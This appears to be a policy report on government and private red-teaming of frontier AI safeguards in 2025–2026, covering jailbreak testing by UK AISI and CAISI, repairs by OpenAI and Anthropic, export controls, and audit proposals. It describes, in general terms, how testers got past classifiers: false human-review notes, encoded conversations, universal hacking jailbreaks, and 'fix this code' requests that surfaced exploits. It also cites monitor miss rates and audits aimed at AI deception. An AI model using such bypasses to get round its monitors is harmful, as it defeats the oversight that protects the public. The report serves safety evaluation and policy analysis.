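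UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports on its attacks. In some product configurations, users could get harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system, so OpenAI changed the configurations. In other cases, it corrected how it enforced its policies or gave its classifiers more training.

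OpenAI reported that by the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. The institute could still find attacks that beat the whole system, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while being developed. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Anthropic had government teams attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses against jailbreaks. The testers got past early versions by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filters didn't recognise it. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) explains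 that the company restructured its safeguards in response, because patching this one exploit would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers found some faults before deployment and others only afterwards.

Both accounts come from the companies, and neither gives a success rate for attacks before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how much safer the products became. But the AI Security Institute recommended both accounts to its readers, which suggests it had no serious objection to them. The institute says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

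### Why a repair doesn't settle the matter

Four private organisations attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could read the reasoning of the separate model that monitors conversations, and they learned immediately when a classifier flagged something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company dealt with all their findings before the launch on 9 July.

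UK AISI had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing attacks that exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI is more cautious about these findings than about the private testers' findings. It says it has "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks the institute reported, and that the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

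OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single prompts that happen to work, because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk hacking content and missed 19.4%. If each exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, an attacker would get through five in a row only about once in 3,600 tries (0.194^5). With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because a method that works once tends to keep working, so a longer task hinders the attacker much less.

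In OpenAI's own test, repairs stopped a known attack. The company used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak in its prompt and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks before the repairs and on none afterward.

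That completely fixes one attack but is weak evidence that the next one will fail. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 only months earlier (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), and the institute still got past OpenAI's later safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, safeguards and alignment. According to Transformer, these tests uncovered several vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless judged that breaking the models' hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days after the launch, both models went offline because of a dispute about one such break.

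### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government imposed its export controls on 12 June after it learned of a report by Amazon, rather than one by CAISI or UK AISI. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, sums up the method as asking the model to fix code. Such requests are hard to block because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

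Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other researchers could repeat most of them if they had Amazon's prompts.

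Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of independent attempts got through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help, though. The classifier also wrongly flags more harmless coding requests from ordinary users.

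CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to be the clearest public case of a government retesting a model before it returned to the market. But CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments that month, so the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic, whose model it had tested. The verdict is also awkward for the government, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, their weakness hardly explains why the model had to go offline.

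Transformer describes the decision as largely political. The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, but the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to President Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI's testing seems to have had little effect. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

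The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic's post documents these dates and the repair well. The account of who persuaded whom is less certain, because it relies partly on anonymous sources and on other outlets' reporting.

### GPT-5.6

There is less public evidence about GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, with CAISI again only peripherally involved. The report doesn't connect the delay with any test result. OpenAI first released the model as a preview and continued to test its safeguards during the preview, according to the system card published at that stage.

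In the final card, OpenAI presents the general release as its own decision. Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both accounts can be true, because a company can reach its own conclusion and still wait for the government's approval. The delay, whatever its cause, probably gave testers more time to find jailbreaks.

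The test results alone don't easily explain why the government treated the two companies differently. Forkast, a trade publication, calls it inconsistent that the government disabled Fable 5 over a jailbreak while OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 broadly, even though UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 may have been more severe.

The difference may have a technical reason. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than any other model, so completely bypassing Fable's safeguards could have been worse than completely bypassing GPT-5.6's. UK AISI also had help from OpenAI that real attackers wouldn't get. But Amazon's bypass wasn't complete, and at the end of June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

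Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score higher on the second, because they worked for several kinds of hacking task.

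A government that adopted such a scale could say in advance at what score it would intervene. It would still need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The only public evidence about those tests comes from press reports and the company's statements. No outside evaluator seems to have published results on the model, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how badly it behaved or whether the company could have fixed it.

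Nobody has reported a government order to shelve the model, but after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had political and commercial reasons to be careful that September. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch, though it is less clear whether they would have stopped this one without those outside pressures.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot, but Anthropic released the model after training it further. In both cases, the developer decided how much evidence was enough.

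### Whom the testers depend on

A developer usually chooses its private testers, may pay them, can often review their reports, and can stop giving them access. OpenAI defends working with the same organisations over many launches because they already know its policies and safeguards. This helps when time is short. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer. Even if it hides nothing, it might describe a fault mildly or not insist on a retest.

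UK AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models, though not for funding. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A government with a legal right to the model could have been less diplomatic. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI could still find faults later, but it lost the chance to find them while Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch.

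Despite this dependence, some of the institute's published findings are harsh. OpenAI's own system card reports that UK AISI broke the safeguards of GPT-5.6 in every round, so OpenAI doesn't publish only flattering results. Readers can't know whether other findings were as harsh and stayed private.

Developers reply that they want outside scrutiny and are making more of it possible. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI said it wanted to preserve "rigorous independent evaluation" and would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other companies to agree on safer testing practices. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let embedded evaluators into their offices. Anthropic has also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting software flaws. These researchers aren't picked by Anthropic, but the company still judges their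 submissions, and they can start only once the model is on sale.

American government testers have to worry about politicians as well as companies. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, according to reports relayed by Transformer. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then, the Associated Press reported in November.

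Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (AP) that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful institutions. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. The centre's informal reporting line to the White House might bring it more money, but it wouldn't protect a director whose findings were unwelcome.

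Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what government testing is for if companies have their own tests and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge. They also don't depend on developers for business, but that independence matters little if their superiors can suppress or soften their findings.

People without access to a model can still check what its developer reports about it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, without testing the models. This kind of review can reveal a missing method or an unsupported claim, but only someone with access to the repaired system can find out whether a repair works.

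### What better assurance would cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for company audits. The levels differ greatly in what they could detect and what they would cost, though the researchers call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
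| AAL-2 | Months at least | Careless safety practices; selective use of favourable results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

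AAL-2 would improve the checking of repairs the most. AAL-1 auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of its internal tests, read the records of its release decisions, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. With that access, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's repairs still worked in the released GPT-5.6 and whether the company had followed its own release procedure.

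CAISI's budget of about $15 million would pay for at most 15 such audits a year, with nothing left for its other work. For a frontier developer, the money probably matters less than the months of staff time and the access to secrets that an audit requires.

The higher levels also have stricter rules on independence. At AAL-2, auditors would have to draw their income from several sources and disclose their terms of engagement, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then have reason to fear losing their accreditation over poor work, as well as losing a client. Such a body would take years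 to build, and the developer would still make the release decision even if the audit were perfect.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a more modest remedy, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. An evaluator that insists on the right to publish can't stop a developer from hiring another that doesn't. Shared conditions could fix this, because if all the competent firms insist on the same terms, the developer has to accept them or explain why it has no outside test.

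Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Minimum conditions cost little money, but evaluators who insist on them may lose access, and a newcomer can always offer to work on less demanding terms.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan is narrower still and covers only the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, giving the NSA director's decisions the outside check they now lack. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres' agreements with the government restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in how the government classifies a model. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as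 they do when they authorise cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners so that organisations could see whether they qualified.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The time may be harder to manage, because the assessors would use some of the 30 days or less that the government has with a covered model.

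The plan also leaves the centres only partly independent. Although they don't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, they depend on the Pentagon, which helps run the process and was in a legal dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

None of these remedies would let a tester stop a launch. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would at least require frontier companies to undergo audits by an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. It would also authorise $100 million for CAISI. Transformer reported in July that a dispute over another part of the draft had left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

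A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A hostile administration would then find it harder to abolish the centre, but companies and officials could still ignore its findings.
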